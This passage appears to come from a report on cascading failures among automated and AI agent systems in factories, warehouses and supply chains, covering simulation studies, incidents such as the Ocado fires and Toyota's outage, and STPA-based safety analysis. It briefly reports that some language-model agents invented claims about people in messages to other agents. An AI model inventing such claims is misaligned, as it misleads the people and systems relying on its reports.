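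Other remedies were just as specific to the task. In the clinic, agents tended to offer urgent patients a later date or a place on a waiting list. Three instructions, including one that forbade such alternatives, raised the success rate of the separate Opus 5 agents from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent. For the software queue, agents that knew the manager's priorities did about as well as a single agent, or better. Some of the loss comes from missing rules that a plant could supply, though the study does not show that two rival suppliers would agree on them.

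### The same supply chain, run again and again

Researchers can measure variation in outputs most easily in a simulation they can repeat exactly. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues used the beer game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each order stock every week. Deliveries take time, and the companies pay for surplus stock and late orders.

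Orders can vary for two reasons, which Long and colleagues separate with a standard identity:

variance of orders = variance caused by demand + average variance that remains when demand is fixed

A textbook ordering rule produces the order amplification described earlier. A language model adds a second source of variation because it can give different answers to the same question. When Long and colleagues held customer demand at 4 units a week, the agents' orders still differed from run to run. The differences were small at the retailer, larger at each company further up the chain, and tended to grow over the weeks.

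In 30 runs with the same sequence of varying demand, a supply chain managed by the small model Qwen-3 4B cost 1,585 on average and 2,847 in its worst run. Asking the model 10 or 100 times for each order and taking the most common answer did not make the chain steadier. The errors were partly systematic, such as overlooking stock already on its way, so the most common answer contained them too.

A spending limit cut the standard deviation of the costs from 26 to 12 per cent of the average. Training one shared model on the experience of all four companies reduced the average cost to 952 and the worst to 1,353. Training a separate model for each company on its own costs made the chain more expensive than it was with no training. A plant whose suppliers each train an agent on their own part of the process could have the same problem.

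In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) tested three other small models in a similar chain, with and without a fire at the supplier. The retailer's orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as demand, compared with 6 to 7 times under a textbook rule. Two of the models often ordered nothing for a while and then a large batch, although the game gave them no reason to. Amar then repeated some games with identical customer demand. In one, the variance of the factory's orders went from 7 times that of demand to 113 times in the repeat. Three games per condition were far too few to tell how the fire affected a particular model.

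Agents in the test also failed by giving no valid answer, a separate problem from poor judgement. In the first round, this happened in 22 of 288 requests to one model. The game recorded each as an order for zero units, which looked like a lack of demand to the next company in the chain. Even with a higher limit on output, the model sometimes used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and never gave an order.

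Agents can also overreact to good information. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) simulates a supply chain of four companies that learn a typhoon may close a port for three days. Demand is 4 units a day and the chance of closure is 50 per cent, so the expected shortage is 6 units. Only the importer receives goods directly through the port, but most of the language-model agents also built up stock at the wholesaler and retailer. Their chains ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a chain that planned for the expected shortage. On average, the warning raised costs for all four models, clearly for two of them, but lowered costs slightly under the best conventional rule. All the companies had received the same warning, so each probably added its own reserve to orders that already included its customers' reserves.

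### Agents in charge of a simulated factory

Köhle and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich ran the experiment closest to plant equipment. They simulated a small factory in which six stations around a conveyor place wooden blocks on plates, inspect them and send them out. An open model with 31 billion parameters ran the factory in three ways: with a coordinator that controlled the conveyor and instructed an agent at each station, with station agents that dealt directly with each other, and with one agent that ran everything.

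All three versions handled five ordinary orders without a failure. The table shows how many runs out of ten succeeded when Köhle and colleagues introduced faults that triggered no alarm.

| Hidden fault | Coordinator and station agents | Station agents only | One agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One station holds only defective blocks | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| A station reports inserting blocks but inserts none | 7 | 10 | 10 |
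| The conveyor reports a move but the plate stays put | 10 | 5 | 4 |

The coordinator was best at finding the conveyor fault because it could concentrate on the routes. But with the defective blocks, it usually sent the plate back and forth between assembly and inspection until time ran out, after about 17 minutes on average. The single agent did something similar with the broken conveyor. No arrangement was best for every fault, so the choice depends on which faults a plant expects.

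A filter removed commands that the machines could not carry out, such as inspecting a plate that had not arrived. It could not prevent the endless loop, because each command in it was valid. Köhle and colleagues did not test a conventional controller on the same faults, so the results do not show whether the agents were better or worse than the controllers they might replace.

### What real equipment changes

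The software experiments leave out inertia, wear and safety interlocks. An interlock blocks a dangerous action even if the control software commands it, for example by cutting a robot's power when someone opens the gate to its cell.

Inertia can protect a plant. A large furnace, for example, hardly responds if an agent raises its target temperature and lowers it again a minute later. Language-model agents also act slowly, taking about three to six minutes on average to solve a challenge in the simulated factory. An agent that only sets targets for fast controllers therefore fits the process engineers' rule that each control layer should be much slower than the one below.

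But inertia also delays the evidence that a command has worked. In the beer game, agents ordered again because earlier orders had not arrived. An agent controlling a furnace might likewise keep requesting heat because its earlier requests had not yet raised the temperature, which would then overshoot long after the agent stopped.

A coding agent can rerun a failed test with almost no harm, but on a factory floor each extra trip around the conveyor wears parts and delays other plates. Reid and colleagues suggest returning a system to its last good state after an error. This works for files and some stock records, but not for two chemicals that have already reacted.

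Interlocks limit the worst outcomes, and the software tasks had nothing comparable. But interlocks also stop machines, and one stopped machine can start a cascade. If the agent in charge does not learn why a robot has stopped, it may send a replacement into the same blocked aisle.

Analytical work on physical systems does not fill this gap. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, explores invented scenarios for power grids and social welfare. In the grid scenario, trading agents imitate each other and make electricity prices unstable. Neither scenario includes a factory, but the grid scenario suggests that one could have a related problem if the agents for its ovens, compressors and robot chargers all chose to start in the same hour of cheap electricity. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025)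 expect failures to travel more often from hardware up to agents than the other way, because agents depend on the layers below them. They also warn that an agent's poor decision can worsen a weakness in those layers, but they report no experiments.

### Can agents coordinate better than older software?

Supporters of these agents can point out that conventional programs coordinate badly when something unexpected happens. After the breakdown in the central aisle, the only information Fleet B's manager had was that a robot's position had stopped changing. An agent for Fleet A could have sent a message explaining that the motor had failed, that a technician would need twenty minutes, and that Fleet A's robots were about to use the side aisle. Engineers would not have had to anticipate that message and define a code for it. Words can also describe coupling, as they did in the four-tank benchmark.

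Experiments also show some benefits from these agents. In the simulated factory, the single agent dealt with the defective blocks in every run without any rule for that fault. Its recorded reasoning included "maybe I should try the other assembly module". Long and colleagues found that their best set-up had costs up to 80 per cent lower than those of student teams playing the same game. According to earlier work cited by Joo and colleagues, negotiation between agents can also reduce swings in orders, although *Factory-simulator* (2026) notes that the steadiest arrangement in those experiments was not the cheapest.

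The strength of this case depends on what the agents replace. They did well compared with students, but less well compared with older software. In Amar's game, simple ordering rules gave the whole chain a better result than the agents did in five of six comparisons, even though the agents used most of their messages to share orders, stock levels and forecasts.

Exchanging messages does not guarantee coordination either. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages (81 per cent) than with them (70 per cent), perhaps because they could still read shared notes on each patient. In the group bookings, more than half of the runs with Claude agents contained at least one invented claim about a person. If Fleet A's agent invented the technician's arrival time, the message would look as credible as a true one, and Fleet B's agent would plan its routes around it.

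## What has actually happened in factories and warehouses?

Most of the failures described so far happened in equations, in simulations or in the invented distribution centre. Records of working plants could show whether real systems fail the same way. However, the incidents that reach the public are mostly fires and complete shutdowns, and it is easy to mistake one of these for a cascade between AI systems. Four questions help to tell them apart:

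- Did several automated systems make decisions? They need not be AI, since thermostats can also work against each other.
- Did the fault pass from one of these systems to another? If they all stopped because they shared a server, it did not.
- Did the systems lack coordination? A fleet with a single fleet manager normally has it, even if the fleet manager makes a mistake.
- Has anyone with access to the records published the cause? Without that, the other three answers are partly guesswork.

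### Erith: a collision without an explanation

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided in a London warehouse run by the online grocer Ocado, and a fire broke out. The robots drive on top of a large grid and lift groceries out of the storage below. About 800 staff left the building before the fire service arrived, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). Around 100 firefighters took until after 2 a.m. the next day to bring the fire under control, and nobody was hurt.

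The fire damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), and robots were filling orders again the following week. The disruption to customers was much larger. The site normally handled about 150,000 orders a week, including some for the supermarket chain Morrisons. The Grocer reported that Ocado cancelled thousands of orders or moved them to other warehouses. Grocery Gazette's *Ocado pledges to stop robots burning down warehouses* puts the lost sales at £35 million. At that year's average Ocado order value of £129, that is about 270,000 orders, or nearly two weeks of the site's normal work.

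Ocado does not seem to have published a reason for the collision. According to Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021), Ocado's first statement mentioned only equipment on the grid, while the press reported that two robots had collided and the fire brigade said the cause was unclear. Ten days after the fire, Ocado Group confirmed that three robots had collided, but did not explain why. Later that year its chief executive, Tim Steiner, blamed the "old robot" design and told The Telegraph that "with the new robots, nothing would have happened", Grocery Gazette reported.

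Steiner's remark may explain why a collision led to a fire, but not why three robots were in the same place. One of them might have lost track of its position, or a wheel might have failed. The routing software might have sent them to the same spot, or one robot might have broken down and the others not been warned in time. Only the last two possibilities involve coordination between robots.

Even if a routing error caused the collision, the Erith fire would not be a failure of unconnected systems, because Ocado operated the whole fleet and, according to Ocado Group's *Final Results* (2022), had developed the warehouse platform's hardware and software in-house. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms connected with AI, lists the fire as Incident 126 on the basis of press reports such as ExtremeTech's *Robot Collision Sets London Warehouse Ablaze, Delays Orders* (2021). The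 listing is reasonable because the fire began with automated robots, but it isn't evidence that an AI decision caused the collision.

### Andover: a documented chain with few decisions in it

Much more is known about an earlier fire at Ocado's warehouse in Andover, because the local fire service investigated it. The building had two grids, each about 120 metres long and 80 metres wide, and people could not enter them. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) gives the sequence of events on the night of 5 February 2019:

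1. At 1:41 a.m., an electric arc started a fire while a robot was charging.
2. The detection system, which samples the air for smoke, failed to respond. An engineer saw the fire at 2:15.
3. Staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 2:26.
4. Staff turned the sprinklers off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly.
5. They turned the sprinklers back on and called the fire service, about an hour after the fire had started.

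The fire spread from the charger, a first-generation model that Ocado used only at Andover, to a plastic lid on top of the robot. Logistics Manager reported that the lid served no practical purpose and that Ocado then removed the lids from its robots. The company also planned to add more heat sensors, because only the chilled grid had any.

The fire burned for four days and destroyed the building. The dense storage grid had none of the forklift aisles that separate racks in a conventional warehouse, so firefighters could not reach the centre of the fire. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019) concluded that, given the delay and the interrupted sprinklers, no firefighting method could have saved the site. According to Logistics Matters, the fire cost Ocado £110 million.

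Andover had hundreds of robots (more than 500 according to the authority's July report, more than 1,000 according to its September report), but none of their decisions was part of the sequence of events. A faulty charger set fire to a robot, and the fire spread through the stored goods. The smoke detection failed separately, and people made the decisions that followed. This was a cascade, but the failures didn't pass from one automated decision-maker to another, and better coordination between the robots would not have stopped it.

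The loss of Andover took away about 10 per cent of Ocado's capacity, and Morrisons temporarily gave up some of its share of the Erith warehouse to help. Morrisons took that share back in February 2021, according to The Grocer. When Erith caught fire five months later, Andover was still closed, so Ocado had one fewer site to take over its orders.

### Toyota: a backup with the same weakness

Toyota's shutdown in August 2023 stopped more production than either fire, and the company explained it within days. During routine maintenance on 27 August, staff deleted and reorganised data that had built up in the parts-ordering system's database. The disk ran out of space, which caused an error and made several servers unavailable. The backup ran on the same system and failed in the same way, so Toyota could not switch to it. Toyota moved the data to a larger server on 29 August, and the plants restarted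 the next day.

The fault stopped 14 factories, roughly a third of Toyota's production capacity, for about 36 hours, according to The Stack's *Server storage snafu stuffs up supernational supply chain*. Toyota is known for receiving parts just in time for assembly, so its factories hold little stock to keep them running without new orders.

Toyota's outage was mainly a common-cause failure. The main servers and the backup both lacked disk space, and neither disrupted the other. The ordering system's failure then cascaded to the factories, which stopped because of missing orders rather than a second program's bad decision. Nothing in Toyota's account involves AI. More coordination between the servers would not have helped, because a backup needs to be different enough from the main system to survive the same problem.

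Toyota's explanation is unusually reliable because the company reproduced the failure while preparing countermeasures. But the explanation is short, and Lee Denham, an engineering director at the backup company Databarracks, told The Stack that it was hard to tell exactly what had happened without more detail. Peter Zaitsev, the chief executive of the database company Percona, pointed out that running out of disk space tends to stop a computer completely, while a shortage of processing power slows it down. A slowdown would have given the operators some warning.

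The same 14 factories had stopped in 2022, after a virus infected a file server at one of Toyota's suppliers, Kojima Industries. In that case the problem did spread from one company to another. The Stack does not explain how the infection led to the shutdown, which may have been a precaution chosen by people rather than an automated response.

### When a cloud outage stops the shelves

When part of AWS failed in December 2021, workers at Amazon's warehouses reported that whole buildings had shut down and posted pictures of the automated shelves standing still (Lawler, 2021, *Amazon outage isn't just online*). The technology news site DIGIT reported that other workers could not scan packages. Truck drivers checked out their loads with pen and paper, but nobody could direct the automated shelves by hand.

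The AWS outage of October 2025 lasted longer. According to AWS, it affected customers from 11:48 p.m. until 2:20 p.m. the next day, although the database that failed first recovered within three hours. The Amazon worker who reported a ten-hour wait must therefore have been held up by later problems in the outage, or by the warehouse's own recovery. GeekWire also quoted customers whose orders did not leave the warehouse on the day they were due.

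This outage is the clearest documented case of an interaction failure inside a data centre. The independent copies of the address-updating program each worked as programmed, but together they caused a failure that spread to other automated systems. AWS published the full sequence of events. However, the programs followed fixed rules, and none of them was part of a factory or warehouse.

For the warehouses, the outage looks more like a common-cause failure. Programs that needed the same cloud service lost it at the same time, however well they were coordinated with each other. The 2024 ransomware attack on Blue Yonder had a similar structure. The public evidence about the outage is also much weaker for the warehouses. It consists of posts by workers, which do not identify which programs failed in a building or in what order.

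### Unreliable robots and disappointing launches

Walmart is automating most of its roughly 200 supply-chain buildings in the United States. *For Walmart, Replacing Humans With Robots Is a Multibillion-Dollar Struggle* (Nassauer, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal in October 2026, reports that the small wheeled robots that move goods break down too often, the usual cardboard boxes are too big for the machines, and some large products, such as big bags of dog food, don't fit into the system at all. Rob Montgomery, who runs the supply chain, said the company was in "peak complexity".

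These reports show that even one of the world's largest retailers has trouble keeping robots running. They do not show that one robot's breakdown disrupts the others, let alone that systems from different suppliers interfere with each other. To estimate that risk, an engineer would need to know how long a broken robot stays in the way, how many others need the same space, and whether throughput falls by more than the broken robot's own output. In the simulations described earlier, a breakdown that a fleet could handle on a quiet day could cause congestion collapse in the same fleet on a busy one.

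The breakdowns are expensive. *Walmart Running Into Trouble as Its Super-Expensive Robots Can't Handle the Realities* (Tangermann, 2026) summarised the Journal's report, in which sources at Walmart said that engineers' pay at the automated warehouses exceeds the payroll of unskilled workers. Walmart is still going ahead with automation. Three weeks later, *Walmart commits US$6bn to warehouse automation* (Peachey, 2026) reported a multi-year deal that covers 25 regional distribution centres.

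Tangermann also mentions Kroger, an American supermarket chain that wrote off $2.6 billion after its automated fulfilment network failed to pay off. This was a failed investment rather than a technical failure. A warehouse can lose money even when every robot works if too few customers order from it. The disruption at the grocery retailer whose new stock system interfered with its handling of perishable food is closer to an interaction failure, because a change in one system upset the work that depended on it. But that account comes from an interview, and the retailer is anonymous.

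There is even less public evidence about clashes between robot fleets. The Open-RMF developer who described unresolved conflicts at working sites did not name the sites, so nobody outside the project can check how serious the conflicts were or which suppliers' robots were involved.

### The incidents side by side

The table applies the four questions to each case. "Unclear" means that the public evidence does not settle the answer.

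| Incident | Several automated decision-makers? | Fault passed between them? | Coordination missing? | Cause public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocado, Andover, 2019 | Yes, but their decisions played no known part | No, fire spread through the goods | No sign of it | Yes |
| Ocado, Erith, 2021 | Yes, a robot fleet | Unclear | Unclear, but one company ran the whole fleet | Only for the fire, not the collision |
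| Amazon warehouses, 2021 | Yes | Mostly a common cause | Unclear | Only for the cloud |
| Toyota and Kojima, 2022 | Unclear | Unclear, but trouble passed between companies | Unclear | Partly |
| Toyota, 2023 | Yes, with fixed rules | Mainly a common cause | No | Yes |
| Blue Yonder's customers, 2024 | Yes | No, a common cause | No | Yes, ransomware |
| AWS data centre, 2025 | Yes, with fixed rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
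| Amazon warehouses, 2025 | Yes | Mostly a common cause | Unclear | Only for the cloud |
| Walmart, 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Partly |

No factory or warehouse incident in the table passes all four tests. The only incident that does took place in a data centre. An engineer could have found the causes of the two best-explained plant incidents, Andover and Toyota, by inspecting a charger or a disk. The Erith incident looks most like a failure between robots, but it lacks an explanation that would show whether it was one.

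The list is not complete, and cases may well exist in company files, court records or trade papers that few people outside one country read. Still, the lack of known cases is some evidence against frequent disasters. If a cascade between AI systems had shut down a large retailer's warehouses for several days, the public would probably have heard of it, because customers would have missed their deliveries and workers would have posted about it, as Amazon's did. The lack of known cases is hardly any evidence against frequent small losses, because a jam that stopped work in one building for an afternoon could happen every week without leaving any public trace.

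### Why so few reports exist

Companies have commercial reasons to keep failures private. Disclosure could make customers doubt an operator's deliveries, or help a robot supplier's rivals win sales. The experts who described warehouse failures to Rodríguez García and colleagues did so anonymously.

Before it published the cause of the Andover fire, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority also weighed Ocado's commercial interests against the public interest. It listed the possible effect on its own relationships with other companies as a risk. It published partly because the findings supported its long-standing campaign for sprinklers. The fire was the first in Britain in a building of this kind, which gave the authority an unusual reason to investigate, and it approved £164,000 for a review team. A robot jam would not have led to such an investigation, because the fire service doesn't attend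 robot jams.

The law doesn't usually require anyone to report these failures either. Accident-reporting rules generally cover injuries and dangerous events such as fires and explosions, but not lost production. Publicly traded companies do have to report large losses, but investors mainly need to know the cost. In its annual results, Ocado Group reported that the Erith fire had reduced capacity, raised costs and slowed the growth in orders. It calculated that its established warehouses would have handled 172 items per labour hour without the disruption, instead of 170. This information wouldn't help an engineer at another company prevent a similar collision.

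Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes summaries of its major failures, with entries for most years since 2019. Its customers run their own businesses on its service and can move to a competitor if they don't trust its explanations, while a warehouse operator's customers only want to know when their parcel will arrive. Amazon does not seem to publish anything similar about its warehouses. GeekWire asked the company about the late deliveries in October 2025 and published its article without an answer.

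Public databases cannot easily fill the gap, because they depend on the same press coverage. Reporters could see the smoke at Andover and the fire engines at Erith, but they would have had no reason to visit a warehouse where two fleets had blocked an aisle for three hours. Counting database entries would therefore greatly underestimate failures that cause delay without visible damage.

Even a company's own records may not show a cascade, because maintenance staff usually log a fault under the machine that stopped. The two accounts of Andover show how much this can leave out. Ocado correctly told investors and the press that the cause was a faulty charger and a plastic lid, but only the fire service's review added the failed smoke detection, the interrupted sprinklers and the late call. Steiner's explanation of Erith is also mostly about the design of one type of robot, with little about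 how three of them collided.

If several suppliers were involved, the record would be even more fragmented. Suppose the jam in the invented distribution centre lasted two hours. The maintenance firm would log six warm motors. Fleet A's supplier would record a blocked aisle, and Fleet B's supplier would record an unknown obstacle in the same place. The order-release optimiser's supplier would record that the picking stations had missed their targets. Each entry would be accurate, and each firm could close its own case. To find the cascade, somebody would have to line up all four logs by time and ask why the motors had become warm. None of the four firms would have access to the others' logs. The operator could ask for them, but would have little reason to once the robots were moving again.

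## How can dangerous interactions be found before a plant starts up, and who must look for them?

Once a plant is running, the evidence of an interaction failure may be scattered across several suppliers' logs. Engineers have a better chance of finding the problem before start-up, when they can still change the design. But traditional safety analysis methods examine one part at a time.

### Why checking each part is not enough

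In failure modes and effects analysis, an engineer lists every component, the ways it can fail and the consequences of each failure. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to the component failures that could cause it. The engineer can then combine the probabilities of the separate failures into a figure for the whole plant.

This approach rests on four assumptions, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out in *STPA Handbook*:

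- Each part operates independently.
- Each part behaves the same in the whole system as it does when an engineer examines it alone.
- No feedback loops or other indirect interactions affect the parts.
- Engineers can examine interactions two at a time and then combine the results.

The invented distribution centre breaks all four. Its fleets share an aisle, and a robot that drives smoothly on an empty floor stops and starts on a crowded one. Warm motors lead to withdrawals, which lead to more traffic and warmer motors. In the ring of four robots at the crossing, no two would have blocked each other without the other two.

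The usual explanation for the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 involves no broken part either. As Leveson and Thomas describe it, sensors on the legs told the software when the lander had touched down, so that it could shut off the engines. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, which engineers expected but the software's requirements did not mention. The programmers had set that part of the software to start running early to spread the load on the processor, so it picked up the false signal and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The lander hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour (Thomas, 2024, *STPA Introduction*). A list of component failures might have included a dead sensor or a crashed program, but in this accident the sensors and the software both worked.

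### A worked analysis of the distribution centre

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. *RL-STPA* (2026) divides the method into five steps, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a bottle of drain cleaner leaks in the central aisle, and a technician has to clean it up on foot. A lamp at the entrance shows when people may go in. Fleet A's manager controls the lamp because the operator bought Fleet A first.

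Step 1 is to list the losses that the analysis should prevent, which here are an injury to a person and orders that miss the six o'clock deadline. A robot driving through the aisle while someone is inside could cause the injury, and an aisle that stays closed too long could delay the orders.

Step 2 is to draw a control diagram, which shows what each controller commands and what information it receives back. The table contains the same information as the diagram would.

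| Controller | What it commands | What information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet A's manager | Fleet A's routes and the lamp | Positions of both fleets, Fleet A's fault codes, the technician's request |
| Fleet B's manager | Fleet B's routes | Positions of both fleets, Fleet B's fault codes |
| Technician | Own movements | The lamp |
| Each robot | Its own wheels and brakes | Its route and its own sensors |

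In step 3, the analyst takes each command and asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Two of the answers are:

- Fleet A's manager turns the lamp green too early, while Fleet B's robots can still enter the aisle.
- Fleet B's manager sends a robot into the aisle while a person is there.

Step 4 is to find out how these unsafe commands could come about. Fleet A's manager receives the technician's request, diverts its own robots and turns the lamp green when the last one has left. Fleet B's manager receives only the robots' new positions. Its software routes robots through aisles with little traffic, and clearing the central aisle has made it the emptiest in the hall, so the software sends Fleet B's robots there. Both managers have worked as designed, but the technician's safety now depends entirely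 on the robots' own sensors.

Step 5 turns the scenario into requirements. The lamp may turn green only after both fleet managers confirm that they have closed the aisle, and neither may reopen it until the technician reports leaving. To protect the deadline, the software should alert a supervisor if the aisle stays closed for more than 15 minutes. These requirements concern messages between the two products, so neither supplier could meet them alone.

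An analyst could find this scenario without reading the routing code, but separate analyses of the two fleets would not reveal it. The analyst would also miss the injury if they left the technician out of the diagram. STPA does not estimate how often the scenario would happen.

### What analysts have found in robot systems

Gianpiero Negri, who leads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, applied STPA to a warehouse robot that carries shelves among people. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) lists nine unsafe control actions, such as a stop command that comes too late. In one scenario, a fleet designed for 20 robots grows to 50, and the delay before a robot reacts rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds, although no part has failed. At its top speed of 2 metres per second, the robot would travel 36 centimetres before reacting, instead of about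 4.

In another scenario, a robot is surrounded by 15 people and 8 other robots. It should issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds, but the delays of the various components add up to 116. Every component stays within its specification, so tests of the separate components would pass. Negri presents these cases as part of a framework still in development, so the figures are not measurements from a warehouse.

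*Applying STPA on Mixed Fleet Factory Scenarios* (Berger, Buysse and colleagues, 2025) examined three scenarios in a factory with mixed fleets, with different numbers of robots and with and without a human operator nearby. It concluded that safe design of each robot was crucial, but that the fleet manager's choice of routes could make the whole system much safer. A supplier cannot judge those routes by testing a robot alone.

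Two controllers can also compete for the same vehicle. In the University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, a remote operator asks a fleet control server for control of a vehicle, HX, and the server grants or refuses the request. One of the hazards is that nobody can slow or stop the vehicle well enough. An analyst would therefore have to consider what happens if the reply is lost and the operator and the server each act as if the other has control.

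*Collision hazard Modeling and Analysis in a multi-mobile robots system transportation task* (Bensaci, Zennir and colleagues, 2023) studies two robots that carry dangerous chemicals around a laboratory. It identifies 29 unsafe control actions, six of them in the communication between the robots. One of the six is sending too much information, which can overload the receiver.

STPA gives no probabilities, so Bensaci and colleagues added a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens moving between places represent changes of state, to estimate how often the robots would collide. In the model, a robot could enter an unsafe state only if a part broke, such as a motor, laser scanner or battery. The model therefore left out interaction failures in which every part works, and a low collision rate would not show that these were rare.

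Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more, and took less time and money. Leveson invented the method, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence. In *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot*, Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to a robot arm that works beside people and to a mobile robot. They noted that real-world examples and practical guidance were still hard to find.

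An analyst can search an ordinary controller for the rule that would produce an unsafe command, but a trained neural network has no such written rule. *RL-STPA* therefore reinterprets the steps of STPA for controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

### From a simulation to the working floor

An analysis lists scenarios, and tests can show which ones happen. CISA and its partner agencies recommend starting with simple tests that engineers can repeat quickly, moving on to more realistic equipment, and testing in production only at the end.

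The cheapest test is a joint simulation, in which models of all the systems run together. In a simulation of Blanken and Oomen's printer, two learning controllers each worked on their own but failed when run together. A supplier that wants to protect its code can provide a sealed model that others can run but not read. But a simulation that omits motor temperatures, for example, could not show that stop-start traffic leads to more withdrawals.

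In virtual commissioning, engineers connect the plant's real control software to a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the equipment. This can expose errors before anyone switches on a machine. The training simulator at the ENEOS chemical plant served a similar purpose. A twin built from old data is least reliable in conditions the plant has never experienced. Before two new fleets start sharing a floor, there are no data on how they operate together.

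Hardware-in-the-loop tests use real controllers or sensors and simulate the rest. They are good at finding delays, and Negri plans one to check that a robot can issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds. But they can mislead. Engineers tested the Mars Polar Lander's software with its real legs and sensors, but had miswired the sensors, so the false signal did not appear. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. A test bench also holds only a few devices, so it cannot reproduce the network traffic of a hundred robots unless engineers simulate that too.

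In fault injection, engineers deliberately break something, delay a message or supply false data. In Köhle and colleagues' simulated factory, hidden faults exposed weaknesses in the agents that ordinary orders had not. But this method tests only the faults that somebody thinks of, and some interaction failures happen without a fault. Engineers should therefore also inject correct but inconvenient behaviour, such as a fleet manager suddenly clearing an aisle.

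Before a new system takes control, it can run silently beside the old one, receiving live data and making decisions that are not carried out. The operators' review at ENEOS was a similar step. Silent running shows whether a system makes sensible decisions with real data, but it cannot reveal feedback because those decisions have no effect. A silent maintenance model might recommend withdrawing six warm robots, but all six would stay in service, so the crowding that warms the other motors would never begin.

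The last test is a staged launch, in which the operator starts with a few machines or one part of the building. Sirris describes a demonstration site where the routes of two makes of mobile robot almost meet at the point where parts arrive from the warehouse, so the fleet software has to anticipate a possible collision. This tests two products together, but one such point reveals little about congestion. Open-RMF's developers changed their minds about unresolved conflicts only after seeing robots at working sites.

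The main weakness of small pilots is their fleet size. Negri plans to test ten robots for 30 days, and then 120 robots for six months. The ten-robot pilot could reveal many faults in individual robots, but not a delay that appears as a fleet grows from 20 to 50 robots. The larger trial might reveal that delay if enough of the 120 robots work in the same area.

### How many runs are enough?

A plant with ten subsystems has 45 pairs of subsystems and 120 groups of three. If each subsystem can run normally, slowly or not at all, there are 405 combinations of states for the pairs (9 each) and 3,240 for the groups of three (27 each). Testing all 59,049 combinations for the ten subsystems together would take more than a year at ten minutes each.

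Engineers can cover the pairs much faster because each run sets the state of all ten subsystems and so tests 45 pairs at once. About 15 well-chosen runs are enough to include all 405 combinations. But these runs could still miss a failure that needs three subsystems in particular states, or one that happens only occasionally.

If a collapse occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times:

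chance of missing the collapse = (1 − p)^n

If a collapse occurs in 3 per cent of runs, engineers who do 30 runs have a 40 per cent chance of missing it. They would need 99 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

| How often the collapse occurs | Chance that 30 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 4% | 29 |
| 3% of runs | 40% | 99 |
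| 1% of runs | 74% | 299 |
| 0.1% of runs | 97% | 2,995 |

If each run represents a working day, a collapse rate of 3 per cent means about nine collapses in a year of 300 working days. Engineers who see no collapse in 30 runs can rule out only rates above about 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Kuckling and colleagues ran their warehouse simulation 96 times at each arrival rate, which gave them almost a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one instance of a collapse that occurs in 3 per cent of runs. On a real floor, 96 eight-hour shifts would take 32 days even if the building ran around the clock. This time saving is the strongest argument for simulation, despite all that simulation leaves out. Engineers must also examine each run separately, because an average can hide the jams.

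The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that the test conditions match those the plant will face. Ninety-nine quiet days in February would be weak evidence about how the plant will behave in the weeks before Christmas. It would be better to use many of the runs to test the busiest traffic the operator expects and the scenarios from the STPA.

### What engineers can prove

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a model of a system always obeys a rule. One common tool, a model checker, checks every state the model can reach. It either confirms that the rule holds or produces a sequence of steps that breaks it.

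The lamp in the central aisle would suit a model checker well. The rule to check is that the lamp must never be green while either fleet can enter. The model needs only the lamp, the technician, the two managers' settings and the messages between them, which together have a few hundred states. The checker could try every order in which messages might arrive late or get lost, so nobody would have to guess which order was dangerous.

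A whole floor is much harder to check. Ten robots on 100 squares can stand in about 6 × 10^19 different arrangements, even without counting their loads, routes or batteries. Engineers therefore simplify the model or verify one rule at a time. *Modeling and safety analysis for collaborative safety-critical systems* (Ali, Punnekkat and Rauf, 2024) uses a type of Petri net whose tokens carry data and whose large models are built from smaller ones. Such methods suit systems that cooperate, but a proof covers only the connections in the model.

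Learned components are also difficult to verify, partly because an engineer cannot define what a person looks like in every possible camera image as exactly as "the lamp is green". In one of Negri's scenarios, a vision model fails to recognise staff in yellow vests because they did not match its training data. Existing tools can prove limited facts about a neural network, such as that small changes in its input never push its output past a set threshold. The computation needed grows quickly with the size of the network, and the robot's perception model in Negri's example has 180 million parameters. Retraining also changes the parameters, so a proof about the old ones no longer applies.

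The ordinary software around the network is often easier to verify than the network itself. If Fleet B's manager rejects every route through a closed aisle, no route suggested by its learned planner can send a robot to the technician. An engineer can verify that check without analyzing the planner, and the proof stays valid after the planner is retrained. The proof would not show that the fleet performs well, because a planner that never moved a robot would also keep the aisle clear.

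### Who has to check the whole plant?

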